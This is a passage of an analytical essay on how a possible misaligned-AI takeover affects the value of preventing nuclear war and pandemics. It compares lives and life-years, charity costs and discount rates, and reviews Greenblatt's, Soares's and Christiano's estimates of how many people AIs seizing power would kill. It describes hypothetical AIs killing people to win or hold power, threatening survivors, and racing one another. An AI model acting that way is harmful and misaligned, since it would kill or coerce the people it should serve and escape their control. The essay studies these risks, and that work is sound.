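The package passes the test even though the calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025, and the benefits to them are worth $517 billion. Assuming a cut of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

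### Counting lives and counting life-years

Shulman and Thornley place the whole benefit at the end of the decade, around 2035. In a world where AI later takes over, the people saved would therefore get ten more years each only if the takeover came around 2045.

If the government counts lives, a later takeover doesn't change the result. It still saves 181,500 Americans, values each at $7 million, and gets $646 billion. If it counts life-years, the result depends on how long people would otherwise have lived. A catastrophe that killed all Americans in 2033 would cause a loss of 14.6 billion life-years, or about 44 for each of 330 million people (the total is from a footnote in the chapter). At $100,000 per year of healthy life, the package is worth $412 billion without a takeover. If a takeover leaves each person ten years instead of 44, the package is worth about $93 billion, less than a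 quarter of its cost.

The size of the fall also depends on how much a life-year is worth and whether later years count for less. The table compares four methods. The last two convert the $7 million value of a life into a value per life-year. One spreads it evenly over 44 years, and the other gives later years less weight, using the same 7% discount rate.

| Method | No takeover | Ten years each | Ten years each, 0.5-point cut |
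|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, at $7 million | $646bn | $646bn | $3,230bn |
| Life-years, at $100,000 | $412bn | $93bn | $466bn |
| $7 million spread evenly over 44 years | $646bn | $146bn | $731bn |
| $7 million spread over 44 years, discounted at 7% | $646bn | $335bn | $1,670bn |

If the spending cuts the risk by 0.1 points and each person gains ten years, only counting lives justifies the $400 billion, but every method justifies it if the cut is 0.5 points. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the first ten years make up about half the value of a 44-year future, so a takeover that removes the other 34 years removes only half the value. An agency that discounts the future heavily should therefore worry less about the takeover than someone who rejects discounting, as many philosophers do.

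American safety regulators generally value each life saved equally, whatever the person's age. The Department of Transportation values a pensioner's life the same as a teenager's, and in 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency abandoned a calculation that valued people over 70 at about a third less, after critics called it a "senior death discount". Health services usually measure benefits in years of healthy life instead. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence generally recommends treatments that cost up to £20,000 to £30,000 per year of healthy life, and American medical researchers often cite a threshold of $50,000. Shulman and Thornley think the American figure has no principled basis, and point out that inflation and growth since the mid-1990s would alone raise it above $100,000.

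Neither practice fits a takeover well. The $7 million figure comes from people who expected to live for decades. They might pay about as much if they expected only ten more years, since they would have no old age to save for, but nobody has measured this. Counting lives becomes absurd as the takeover gets closer, because an agency would pay the full $7 million to save someone the day before it. Counting life-years avoids this problem. For a takeover ten years away, the discounted version in the last row is perhaps the fairest. By that standard, Shulman and Thornley's package falls slightly short on their cautious assumptions and passes easily on the assumptions they actually believe.

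### The price of saving a child

Governments could also save lives far more cheaply abroad. GiveWell estimates that its grants from 2022 to 2024 saved a life for every $3,500 spent on vitamin A supplements, $4,000 on malaria medicine, $4,500 on payments to parents who bring infants for vaccination, and $5,500 on insecticide-treated nets. A donor who wants to do the most good should compare the cost per life saved by preventing catastrophes with these figures instead of with $7 million.

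A takeover also reduces what the charities achieve. Saving a child for $5,000 costs about $83 per year of life if the child lives 60 more years, but $500 per year if a takeover kills everyone in ten years. Cutting the chance of the standing catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points saves 0.001 × 10 billion = 10 million expected life-years. Saving that many through the charities would cost $5 billion, so a project that makes this cut for less is the better buy. With GiveWell's range of prices, the break-even point is between $3.5 billion and $5.5 billion.

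Without a takeover, the same cut saves 40 million life-years, but the charities save a life-year for $83, so the break-even point is about $3.3 billion. A takeover therefore makes prevention look better compared with the charities, because it takes away 50 of the child's 60 years but only 30 of the average victim's 40. Anyone who gives up on preventing nuclear war because of AI and gives to malaria charities instead has subtracted the years lost to a takeover from the benefits of prevention but not from those of the charities.

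Timing can shift the comparison back toward nets. A net saves a child within a few years, while a cut in risk spread evenly over the decade before takeover saves people who have only five years left on average. The break-even point is then $2.5 billion.

Shulman and Thornley's package doesn't come close to these prices. Cutting the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, so at $400 billion each life costs $80,000. At 0.5 points, each costs $16,000. A calculation in a forum discussion reached a similar price from another published estimate, that $250 billion would cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by a hundredth of its current level. With Ord's 3% risk and 8 billion people, a life costs about $104,000. Another participant objected that this figure is too low for anyone who counts only people alive now, because many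 of them will have died or grown old by the time a catastrophe strikes.

The average hides large differences within the package. The nuclear measures cost up to $10 billion. At that cost, they would match a charity that saves a life for $5,000 if they cut the chance of a war that kills 5 billion people by 0.04 percentage points. That is about 8% of the nuclear risk this decade on Ord's estimate, and good diplomacy might or might not achieve it. The wastewater network would cost $18.4 billion to build and $10.4 billion a year to run in the United States alone, so it would have to save many more lives to match the same charity.

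A commenter in a forum debate about nuclear grants guessed that any project against nuclear war good enough to rank among the world's best for future generations would also look tremendous for the deaths it would avert now. Most of the willingness to pay for such a project should then come from averting those present deaths. The commenter still favoured giving nuclear work unconnected with AI less than 1% of what they would give to AI at the margin, because they thought AI poses larger and more likely near-term risks that are also more neglected and easier to reduce.

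The nuclear-risk profile estimates a 0.01% chance of an existential catastrophe and a 10% chance of a war that kills more than a tenth of humanity. A project that cut both by a tenth would lower existential risk by only 0.001 percentage points, but it would save at least 8 million lives in expectation, worth $40 billion at the price charities pay to save a life. A takeover in ten years would shorten those lives, but the years before it would still have value. The guess is much less plausible for projects that do little except help humanity recover, such as the refuges that Shulman and Thornley suggest governments fund when citizens want to pay for them. A refuge for a few thousand people would save almost nobody alive now, and a takeover soon afterwards would remove most of its purpose.

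### GiveWell's discount rate and transformative AI

If transformative AI is near, charity evaluators should arguably lower their estimates too, and people have debated this about GiveWell since at least 2022. GiveWell's discount rate was 4% a year, so it valued a benefit next year 4% less than the same benefit now. The largest part, 1.7 points, was there because GiveWell expected the people it helps to grow richer. Another 1.4 points covered "temporal uncertainty", the chance that a catastrophe, political instability, a major economic change or a similar upheaval stops the benefits from arriving.

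OscarD (2022), in *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, objected that 1.4% a year was far too low if it was meant to include transformative AI. A forecast at the time gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, 18 years away, which is equivalent to a constant 3.8% chance each year. A survey of 738 experts had a median date of 2059, which implies 1.9% a year. An overall discount rate of 7% would reduce the estimated value of charities that treat children for parasitic worms by about 45%, because much of the benefit is higher earnings many years later. A rate of 5% would reduce it by 19%.

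Replies to the post distinguished AI futures that people survive from those they don't. If people survive the arrival of transformative AI, it might not affect the poorest countries for years, and a child saved from malaria might live longer and better than we now expect. On this view, the value of life-saving programmes should be discounted only for the chance of extinction or a global catastrophe. If a 3.8% yearly chance of transformative AI were a 3.8% yearly chance of death, a child with 60 years ahead could expect to live only about 23 of them, compared with about 40 at 1.4%. For someone unsure about takeover, the right number depends on how likely transformative AI is to kill people, which can't be inferred from when it arrives.

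GiveWell commissioned a review of the whole rate in 2023. Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* recommended 4.3%, but the increase came from faster expected income growth and a corrected formula, not from AI. Rethink Priorities spent less time on temporal uncertainty than on other parts of the rate. It found GiveWell's figure roughly in line with other estimates, including estimates of existential risk from groups linked to effective altruism (0.1% to 2.3% a year), and advised GiveWell to explain its reasoning more fully. It also tentatively supported GiveWell's practice of discounting health benefits only for temporal uncertainty. Sanjay Joshi of the charity analysts SoGive noted, in an entry to a contest for criticism of GiveWell, that GiveWell discounted future averted deaths at 0.5% in its model of the vaccination charity New Incentives.

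An outside evaluator who checked the review in January 2026 also recommended a 4.3% discount rate, but noted enormous uncertainty about the inputs (*Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"*, 2026). *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026), which covers all three evaluations, reports disagreement over how to discount health benefits, the part that matters most for saving lives.

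GiveWell doesn't seem to have changed its approach since. In its September 2026 explanation of how it uses cost-effectiveness estimates, GiveWell (2026) calls its numbers "extremely rough" and doesn't mention AI or a discount rate. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (GiveWell, 2026) explains that GiveWell lowered its funding threshold from eight to six times its benchmark, the value of giving cash to very poor people, because it expects more money. Since money first goes to the cheapest ways of saving lives, saving the next life will probably cost more than the averages above, which makes prevention slightly more competitive.

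Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives faster AI progress as a secondary reason to spend global health money sooner. Its argument is that if AI goes well, the world will become much richer and poor people will need less help later. ScienceMon, a biologist who has pledged to give to charity, points out in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025) that expecting a disaster is also a reason to give sooner, since a donor who dies before 2040 can't help anyone in 2040.

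Even money spent sooner can lose value if takeover cuts short the lives it saves. Coefficient Giving's new bar is a year of healthy life for $100. Saving a life for $5,000 meets that bar if the person gains 60 healthy years, but costs five times too much if they gain only ten. Coefficient Giving's staff evidently aren't sure of a fatal takeover in ten years, because if they were, they would have to accept a higher price or stop funding GiveWell's average charity.

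Much of the charity world still plans as if AI were irrelevant. Chris_Conrad (2026), who works in animal-welfare funding, criticizes this in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* and puts at least a 50% chance on very capable AI within one to six years. In a discussion called *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, a worker at the Against Malaria Foundation said that AI timelines don't matter day to day to their job of making net distribution more efficient and transparent. That is a reasonable attitude for someone distributing nets, but less so for a donor deciding between nets and something else.

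### How bad is a death that was coming anyway?

Counting life-years assumes that the harm of a death equals the years of life it takes away. This applies what philosophers call the comparative account of harm, on which an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and the harm is the size of the difference. Dying at 30 is usually worse than dying at 90 because it takes away more life.

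The moral philosopher Jeff McMahan presents a difficult case for the comparative account. A young cavalry officer rides in the Charge of the Light Brigade, and a soldier named Ivan shoots him dead. If Ivan had missed, a second soldier, Boris, would have killed him moments later. On this account, Ivan took only a few moments of life from the officer, and Boris took none because he didn't kill him. Yet the officer died young, and it seems plain that he lost decades.

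One defence is to consider the harm done by the whole battle as well as by Ivan's shot. Without that shot, another would have killed the man moments later, but without the battle he would probably have had a long life. The battle therefore harmed him enormously, even though neither shot alone made much difference. Derek Parfit similarly argues that people can harm someone together when none of them does so alone. In his example, one person tricks a victim into drinking a deadly poison, and another kills the victim painlessly before the poison works. Together they deprive the victim of the rest of his life.

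Other critics deny that harm depends on what would otherwise have happened. Elizabeth Harman and Seana Shiffrin have defended accounts on which causing someone pain, injury or death harms them regardless. On these accounts, Ivan did the officer serious harm. But such an account needs some other way to rank harms. If it ranks every death equally, it implies that saving the officer for a few moments is as good as saving him for 50 years, which few people would accept.

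For someone deciding whether to prevent a war, the defenders of the comparative account have the stronger argument. In the running example, the war and the takeover together would take 40 years from a person, just as the two bullets took the officer's future, but preventing only the war would give back ten. The puzzle about the officer concerns how great a misfortune he suffered. However great it was, a medic who could save him only from Ivan would gain him only moments.

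Thinking of the two events together does reveal something the separate calculation hides. For the billion people the war would kill:

- Preventing only the war saves 10 billion life-years.
- Preventing only the takeover saves none, because the war has already killed them.
- Preventing both saves 40 billion.

Thirty billion of these life-years are gained only if people prevent both the AI takeover and the earlier nuclear war or pandemic. Success at either therefore makes the other more valuable. Someone who assumes the takeover will happen would credit preventing the war or pandemic with 10 billion life-years, while someone who expects others to stop the takeover would credit the same work with 40 billion.

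Some moral views give more weight to saving a person than to the years that person gains. Many people think a 70-year-old has as strong a claim to be rescued from a fire as a 40-year-old, although the younger person would gain far more years. Doctors treat heart attacks in patients whose cancer will probably kill them within ten years, and few people think this is a waste. On such views, the billion people saved from the war have nearly as strong a claim to be saved as people who would go on to live full lives, and regulators who count lives saved treat them the same way. These views get harder to defend as the remaining time shrinks to months or days. There is no obvious cutoff, but ten years seems more than long enough.

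### What life-years leave out

Ten years is long enough for a parent to see an eight-year-old grow up, or for a student to train as a doctor and practise. The first ten of someone's remaining 40 years may therefore be worth more than a quarter of the total, particularly for people who are already raising a child or training for a career. They may be worth less for others, such as a five-year-old who is saved from the war but dies at 15, because much of what makes childhood valuable is that it leads to adulthood.

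Counting life-years also leaves out suffering. Both the Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have recommended placing a higher value on preventing cancer deaths than accidental deaths, because dying of cancer is usually worse. Shulman and Thornley think preventing deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics should also be valued more highly for this reason. A later takeover doesn't make a famine less painful. But in a fatal takeover, the people saved from the famine still die, perhaps badly, so prevention spares them the difference in suffering between the two deaths.

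The largest omission is probably the harm to survivors. The example catastrophe leaves about 7 billion people alive, many of them bereaved, hungry or poor. If it made their lives a fifth worse for ten years, they would lose the equivalent of 14 billion healthy life-years, more than the 10 billion the dead lose before the takeover. If the survivors would have recovered after ten years anyway, the takeover hardly reduces this part of the benefit. Prevention is then worth 24 billion healthy life-years with the takeover and 54 billion without it, so it keeps 0.44 of its value instead of 0.25. If the survivors' lives were only 5% worse, the share is 0.31. If their lives would have been a fifth worse for 40 years without the takeover, the share is 0.25 again, because the takeover cuts their losses short too.

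COVID-19 is some evidence that much of a pandemic's harm falls on survivors, and falls early. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which assumed 625,000 American deaths. Valued at $7 million each, the deaths account for about $4.4 trillion. Most of the rest is lost output, lasting illness and distress, much of it within a decade. Their pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year, so they pay for themselves if they lower the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.19 percentage points. Even if a coming takeover made the deaths count for nothing, the measures would only have to lower it by 0.26 points, about a quarter of the 1% yearly risk implied by one such pandemic per century.

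## Takeovers that leave humans alive

In the running example, preventing the catastrophe keeps 0.25 of its value because everyone dies when misaligned AI takes over ten years later. If some people survive the takeover, some of the billion people saved earlier get more than ten extra years, so prevention is worth more. The increase depends on how likely a person is to survive and how good life is afterwards. Estimates of the death toll from a takeover range from about half of humanity to nearly everyone.

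### Greenblatt's estimate

The most explicit estimate is the one Ryan Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research in 2025. Given a takeover, he expects about 50% of living people to die and thinks extinction is about 25% likely. He separates three causes of death:

- Industrial expansion after the takeover. AIs that build as fast as they can might boil the oceans, strip the biosphere for energy and materials, or take the whole planet apart.
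- The struggle for power. Killing many people, or everyone, might help AIs win or stay in control, and AIs that tried and failed to take over could also kill many.
- Aims that concern people directly. Humans are prominent in AI training, so an AI might end up with aims about humans that involve killing them or altering them beyond recognition.

Industrial expansion would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that they would have at least a small reason, and an 80% chance that a small reason would be enough. Together these give a roughly 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68) that the AIs have a small reason and it is enough. He raises this slightly because some AIs might have a much stronger reason and others might not want to expand quickly. He ends with a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance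 that it kills everyone.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | about 30% |
| Struggle for power, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | about 25% |
| Aims that concern people | 4% | not stated (8% chance of many deaths) |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, close to what his separate figures give if the causes are independent. Each person's chance of dying is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51, or about even.

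Greenblatt's estimate of deaths in the struggle for power draws partly on the history of coups, which usually kill only a small part of a country's population. Several commenters on Redwood Research's notes doubted that coups are a good guide. Coup leaders want subjects to rule and foreign buyers for their exports, while an AI may need neither. An AI only slightly more capable than humanity would also have to fear survivors, who might launch missiles or build a rival AI. Greenblatt answered that an AI gaining power gradually would provoke a stronger response by killing people early, and would gain little by killing them once it had won. His answer is more convincing for a patient AI with no rivals than for a hurried one competing with other AIs.

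### What sparing people would cost an AI

Greenblatt's 85% depends on how little an AI would lose by sparing people, and the main loss would come from delay. The universe's expansion keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the later an AI starts colonising space, the fewer it can reach. Greenblatt thinks that moving people into shelters would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A month is about a hundred-billionth of ten billion years, so the AI would plausibly lose well under a billionth of the resources it could ever reach.

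Preserving Earth itself would take more of the AI's resources, because the AI would have to do more of its early building in space, but Greenblatt thinks this would probably also take less than a billionth of them. Uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running the scans as software, would take the least, and he thinks it might need only about a trillionth.

An AI could have a reason to spare people even if it cared about them only slightly. It might also expect others, such as aliens it met later, to compensate it for doing so. Greenblatt includes acausal trade, in which two parties who never communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Humans or aliens elsewhere who want people here to survive might give the AI a reason to spare them through such a trade. When a reader asked how much of his confidence came from trade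 and how much from AIs' own concern, he guessed 60% from trade and 40% from concern.

In a later comment, Greenblatt estimated a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He estimated a 75% chance that trade would give them an incentive to do so, provided that the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.84, close to his original 85%. But he agreed that they are correlated, and the conditions on the 75% might not hold, so the combined chance should be lower.

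He had become more pessimistic by then, and put the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity at about 35% and the chance of something close to extinction at about 25%. If these figures replace his original 25% and 15% and the rest stays the same, the overall chance of extinction becomes about one-third and the average death toll rises to about 55% of humanity.

An AI with a small motive to spare people might still fail to do so, for several reasons. If it cared far more about this month than the next, it might be unwilling to accept even a short delay to spare them, although Greenblatt points out that such an AI would also have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal. AIs racing one another might be unable to agree to spare people, because whichever slowed down would lose ground. And an AI might neglect the goal, just as people and organisations tend to neglect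 tiny, easy goals unrelated to their main work.

### The case that everyone dies

Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks humans would be very unlikely to survive an AI takeover. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he argues that even an AI indifferent to people would kill them. It could use the large amount of energy in living things. It could also kill everyone as a side effect of enclosing the Sun to capture its light, which would freeze Earth. And people who had built one superintelligence could build another that might threaten the first, so killing them would be easier than watching them forever.

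People who doubt that a misaligned AI would kill everyone often point out that humans haven't killed all the cows. Soares replies that humans keep cows because they can't yet turn the matter in a cow into something more useful. Horse numbers fell sharply after cars were invented, and most remaining horses are kept because people like them. He concludes that people would be safe only if the AI liked having them around, which nobody knows how to ensure.

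*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a misaligned AI could have reason to spare people even if it doesn't care about them. In its model, an acquisitive AI far stronger than humans chooses between trading with them and stealing from them. If people can flee, unlimited theft drives them away and leaves the AI less to take later. If they can't flee, the AI still takes only part of what they make. People can also threaten to produce only enough to live on, which makes theft unprofitable and leads a patient AI to pay in advance.

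The model works only as long as people make something that the AI can't make more cheaply itself. Soares expects that a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner, so trade might only delay the deaths. Even a delay would matter to people alive now. If the AI killed everyone five years after taking over, the people saved in the standing example would each gain 15 years instead of ten, and the share of value kept would be 0.38.

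Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths at about 50%. He later said that 50% was also about right as the chance of death for someone worried about their own life. He estimated that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks humans would spend much more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

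Christiano thinks an AI could be completely indifferent to humans, but that this is less likely to cause human deaths than three other things. The most likely cause is conflict between AIs, because if they delayed for a few days to spare humans, they would lose almost nothing as a group, but one of them could lose a large part of its share. A weak AI might also kill people, or carry out threats against them, because it couldn't otherwise be sure of winning. Finally, an AI might have aims that conflict with human survival, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre.

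They disagree mostly about how likely an AI is to care a little about people. Soares thinks making an extremely capable AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care about something resembling humans, but expects it to build an improved substitute and let the actual humans die. According to Lawfare's summary, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky compares AI aims with human appetites. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, yet people crave ice cream, and AI trained to be helpful could likewise end up with strange aims for which humans are of little use.

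Readers of Greenblatt's notes raised two further objections. One concerns what it means for an AI to care slightly about humans. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents doesn't spend 1% of their money on apples; they just buy peaches. Similarly, an AI that mildly preferred a world with people in it might still prefer an extra galaxy, and even a billionth of the reachable galaxies could include a whole one, with a hundred billion stars. Greenblatt replied that he meant a kind of caring that leads an AI to give up a tiny fraction of what it has. He argued that this kind of caring is fairly natural, since most humans wouldn't kill a planet of aliens to gain a galaxy. The objectors answered that he was generalising from a single example, humans, who evolved to live with one another, unlike AIs.

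The other objection is that a takeover is itself evidence that the AI doesn't care about people. If developers had given it real concern for people, it probably wouldn't have taken over. A reader on Redwood Research's site therefore gave only a 10% to 15% chance that the AI would care even a little, for any reason. The estimate included about 1% from aims learned in training, 1% from trade with humans in other branches of the universe who had solved alignment, and 5% to 10% from trade with aliens.

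This objection is strong against concern learned in training but much weaker against trade, which doesn't depend on developers succeeding at anything. However, trade is the most speculative part of Greenblatt's estimate. Ignoring it entirely would lower his 85% to 35%, and the chance that people survive expansion would fall from about 70% to 0.35 × 0.8 = 28%. After allowing for deaths in the struggle for power, each person would have about a one in five chance of surviving.

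### Few deaths or nearly all

In 2026 another writer replied to Greenblatt that a takeover is unlikely to kill only around a third or half of humanity. The writer argues that people who saw the oceans start to boil would fight back, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to kill everyone. Societies also tend to hold together until their defences fail and then collapse quickly, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals. The writer compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard, and only a few kill around a third or half. The writer also doubts that an AI would carefully weigh what it would lose by sparing people, because current models that defy their users often seem confused or malicious.

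The writer gave these chances, which seem to cover all futures with superintelligent AI and not only takeovers:

- 29% that AI kills everyone, or keeps a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions
- 8% that it kills between 1% and 99% of people
- 63% that it kills fewer than 1%

Given a takeover, the writer expects about 89% of people to die. That figure follows if the middle group loses half its people on average and the first two groups are the only takeovers: (0.29 + 0.04)/0.37 = 0.89. But this leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody, which Greenblatt and Christiano think are likely. If only 10 of the remaining 63 percentage points were such takeovers, the expected death toll would fall to 0.33/0.47, or about 70%. Much of the gap between 50% and 89% may therefore come from differences in what people count as a takeover.

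Such disagreement was still common in 2026. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) noticed that effective altruists who care about the far future now worry more about AI risks other than extinction. She suggested that the reasons might include more promising prospects for alignment, faster AI progress and concerns about the US government, but she also suspected social causes and wasn't sure how much to change her mind. One reader maintained in the discussion that extinction is the most likely result if humans lose power.

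These figures are all judgements, since nobody has observed an AI takeover. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. The article also describes people's probabilities of doom as "gut feeling". Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort". An earlier estimate under Soares's essay, apparently also Greenblatt's, gave a 50% chance that AI kills more than 99% of people. When a reader asked why it was so high, the commenter replied that it felt "more like 1⁄3 ish today" and later lowered it to about 20%.

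### What counts as death

Greenblatt's death toll includes some people whose bodies or minds survive. If an AI rewired someone's brain without consent, so that they became a completely different person, he would count it as a death. He would also count uploading someone who would object to it even after thinking it over, but not uploading someone who agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection.

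He defines extinction as all humans dying within 300 years because of the takeover. An AI that let everyone live out a normal life but allowed no more births would therefore cause extinction without shortening the life of anyone alive now. The value to the present generation depends far more on when people die than on whether the species ends.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that a probability of avoiding extinction means little unless it comes with a period. The paper also argues that the collapse of civilisation doesn't imply extinction, since people live in scattered places and some depend little on modern infrastructure. An AI process that destroyed the world's institutions would need an additional mechanism to kill everyone, such as industrial expansion that made Earth uninhabitable or a deliberate hunt for survivors.

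Published probabilities of "doom" can't be used as estimates of human survival because people define doom differently. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal poll from December 2025, about 80% of 21 respondents didn't count the loss of human power as doom. A 20% chance of doom may therefore refer only to extinction, or it may also include takeovers that everyone survives.

### Adding survival to the sum

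Suppose each of the billion people saved from the catastrophe lives ten years until the takeover and survives it with probability s. The survivors live their remaining 30 years at quality w, where 1 is an ordinary life, 0 is a life no better than being dead, and negative numbers are lives worse than death. On average, prevention gives each person 10 + 30 × s × w years of ordinary life. Without a takeover it would give them 40, so

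share of value kept = (10 + 30sw)/40.

If s is 0, the result is the 0.25 of the original argument. The table gives some other cases.

| Case | s | w | Share of value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0 | – | 0.25 |
| 89% die, and survivors live ordinary lives | 0.11 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Half die, and survivors live ordinary lives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Half die, and survivors live half as well | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
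| Half die, and survivors' lives are as bad as ordinary lives are good | 0.5 | −1 | −0.13 |

Greenblatt thinks people should act much the same whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90%. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to work against takeover, which would be terrible either way. But the death toll greatly affects the value of preventing an earlier catastrophe. The share is 0.81 if 25% die and 0.33 if 90% die, so the same project is worth about two and a half times as much in the first case.

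The chance of survival matters most when the takeover is close. If it comes in two years and kills everyone, prevention keeps only 2/40, or 0.05, of its value. If half of humanity survives and lives ordinary lives, the share is (2 + 38 × 0.5)/40, or about 0.53, roughly ten times as much. With a takeover in 20 years, the same survival rate raises the share only from 0.5 to 0.75. So someone who expects takeover very soon can dismiss other work on that basis only if they also believe that almost nobody will survive.

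The effect on lasting protection is also large. Ending a yearly risk h of a catastrophe that would kill K people saves h × K × 10²/2 life-years before a takeover in ten years, and survival adds s × 30 years on average for each person saved. The total is

h × K × (10²/2 + s × 10 × 30) = h × K × (50 + 300s) life-years.

The formula assumes that the catastrophe couldn't happen after the takeover, because the AIs would then control the weapons and laboratories. With a yearly risk of 0.5%, a billion potential victims and a 50% chance that people survive the takeover, the project saves 1 billion life-years, compared with 250 million if the takeover kills everyone. The share of the project's value that is kept rises from 0.06 to 0.25. If the chance of survival, s, is 0.11, the share is only 0.10.

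Survival also changes the comparison with malaria charities, though only modestly. If half of people survive a takeover in ten years and go on to live ordinary lives, a child saved from malaria gains 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 35 years instead of ten, so the charities save a year of life for about $143 instead of $500. Cutting the chance of the standing catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points saves 25 million expected life-years instead of 10 million. The reduction therefore beats the charities if it costs less than about $3.6 billion. The break-even cost is $5 billion if nobody survives and $3.3 billion without a takeover, and it moves toward the second figure as survival becomes more likely.

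### What survival might be like

In the best ordinary case, the AIs leave people alone on Earth and expand elsewhere. For most survivors, w might then be close to 1, since few people have much say over world affairs today. They would still work, marry and bring up children. They would lose any collective power to decide their future, and some would mind this enormously, but the loss seems very unlikely to make an average life only half as good. Poverty after a violent takeover, or an AI that kept taking part of what people produced, could lower w much more.

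An AI might also keep people alive without preserving their world. Greenblatt notes that a very small motive wouldn't stop an AI from boiling the oceans while people lived in shelters. Life in a crowded shelter might be worth much less than an ordinary life, especially for people who had lost their homes and most of their families. If it were worth 0.3 as much, and half of people survived, the share of value kept would be 0.36, not much above the original 0.25.

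A small protected population would help almost none of the people alive now. If the AI kept a million people in a reserve, as humans keep rare animals, each person's chance of being among them would be about 1 in 8,000. The share of value kept would round to 0.25. Humanity would survive, but someone who cares only about present people would have almost no more reason to value preventing an earlier nuclear war or pandemic than if the AI killed everyone.

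It is less clear whether uploaded minds count as survivors. Some people would regard an upload as a continuation of their own life, perhaps a much longer one, while others would regard it as a copy made during or after their death. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought that many religious people would find being uploaded and traded to aliens more frightening than dying. If half the survivors in the even-odds case are uploads, someone who counts uploads as survivors still gets 0.63, while someone who counts them as dead halves s to 0.25 and gets 0.44.

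Another reader objected that an AI might store the scans without ever running them, in case it later met an alien buyer. Greenblatt agreed that an upload nobody ever runs is dead. He expected that an AI that had bothered to make the scans would run at least some of them, because this would take so few resources. But an AI that wanted the scans only for trade would have no obvious reason to run them before it found a buyer.

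The most troubling possibility is that survivors' lives would be worse than death. Greenblatt thinks AIs are unlikely to have aims that require harming people, but he mentions that an AI might hurt people, or threaten to, to extract something from another powerful AI or alien that cares about them. If half of people survived (s = 0.5) and their lives were on average as bad as ordinary lives are good, prevention would have negative value for the people it saved. At the same survival rate, prevention would have no value if the average w were −2/3, because the bad years after the takeover would cancel the ten good years before it.

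That average is hard to reach unless most survivors suffer or some suffer extremely. If one survivor in ten had a w of −1 and the rest lived ordinary lives, the average w would be 0.8 and the share 0.55. But prevention would be worthless if about 15% of survivors had lives ten times as bad as ordinary lives are good. The same reasoning applies to hospitals and seat belts, which also save people who might live to see the takeover. Few people would stop treating the sick for such an uncertain reason, and it is no better a reason to let a war happen.

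### Very long lives

The largest possible effect comes from AI that lets people survive and keeps them from ageing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates that people alive today have about 40 years left on average, the same as in the standing example. If medicine held everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, they would live roughly 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007). Bostrom applies this only to AI that goes well, and assumes that failure kills everyone immediately.

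But an AI that took over and spent even a trillionth of its resources on people could probably provide the same medicine. If half of people survive the takeover and get 300 more good years each, prevention gives each person it saves an average of 10 + 0.5 × 300 = 160 years. The share of value kept is then 160/40 = 4, meaning that preventing the catastrophe is worth four times as much as it would be with no takeover.

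One participant in the debate with Christiano argued that, on Christiano's view, an AI that was even one-trillionth kind might give survivors a small utopia, with longer and happier lives than they would have had without AI. Christiano replied that the AI might also have stronger, conflicting preferences about people, such as wanting to keep them for study or to change them into something it liked better.

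The share of 4 depends heavily on how much we value distant years. Many people would rather add ten years to a life of 30 than to a life of 300. Bostrom represents this with a measure from health economics, under which x years of life are worth x^0.74, and the share falls to about 2.5. He also uses a discount rate of 3% a year, which removes most of the value of centuries far in the future. At that rate, ten years are worth about 8.6 years now, 40 are worth 23.3, and 310 are worth 33.3. The share is then (0.5 × 8.6 + 0.5 × 33.3)/23.3 = 0.9, slightly less than with no takeover.

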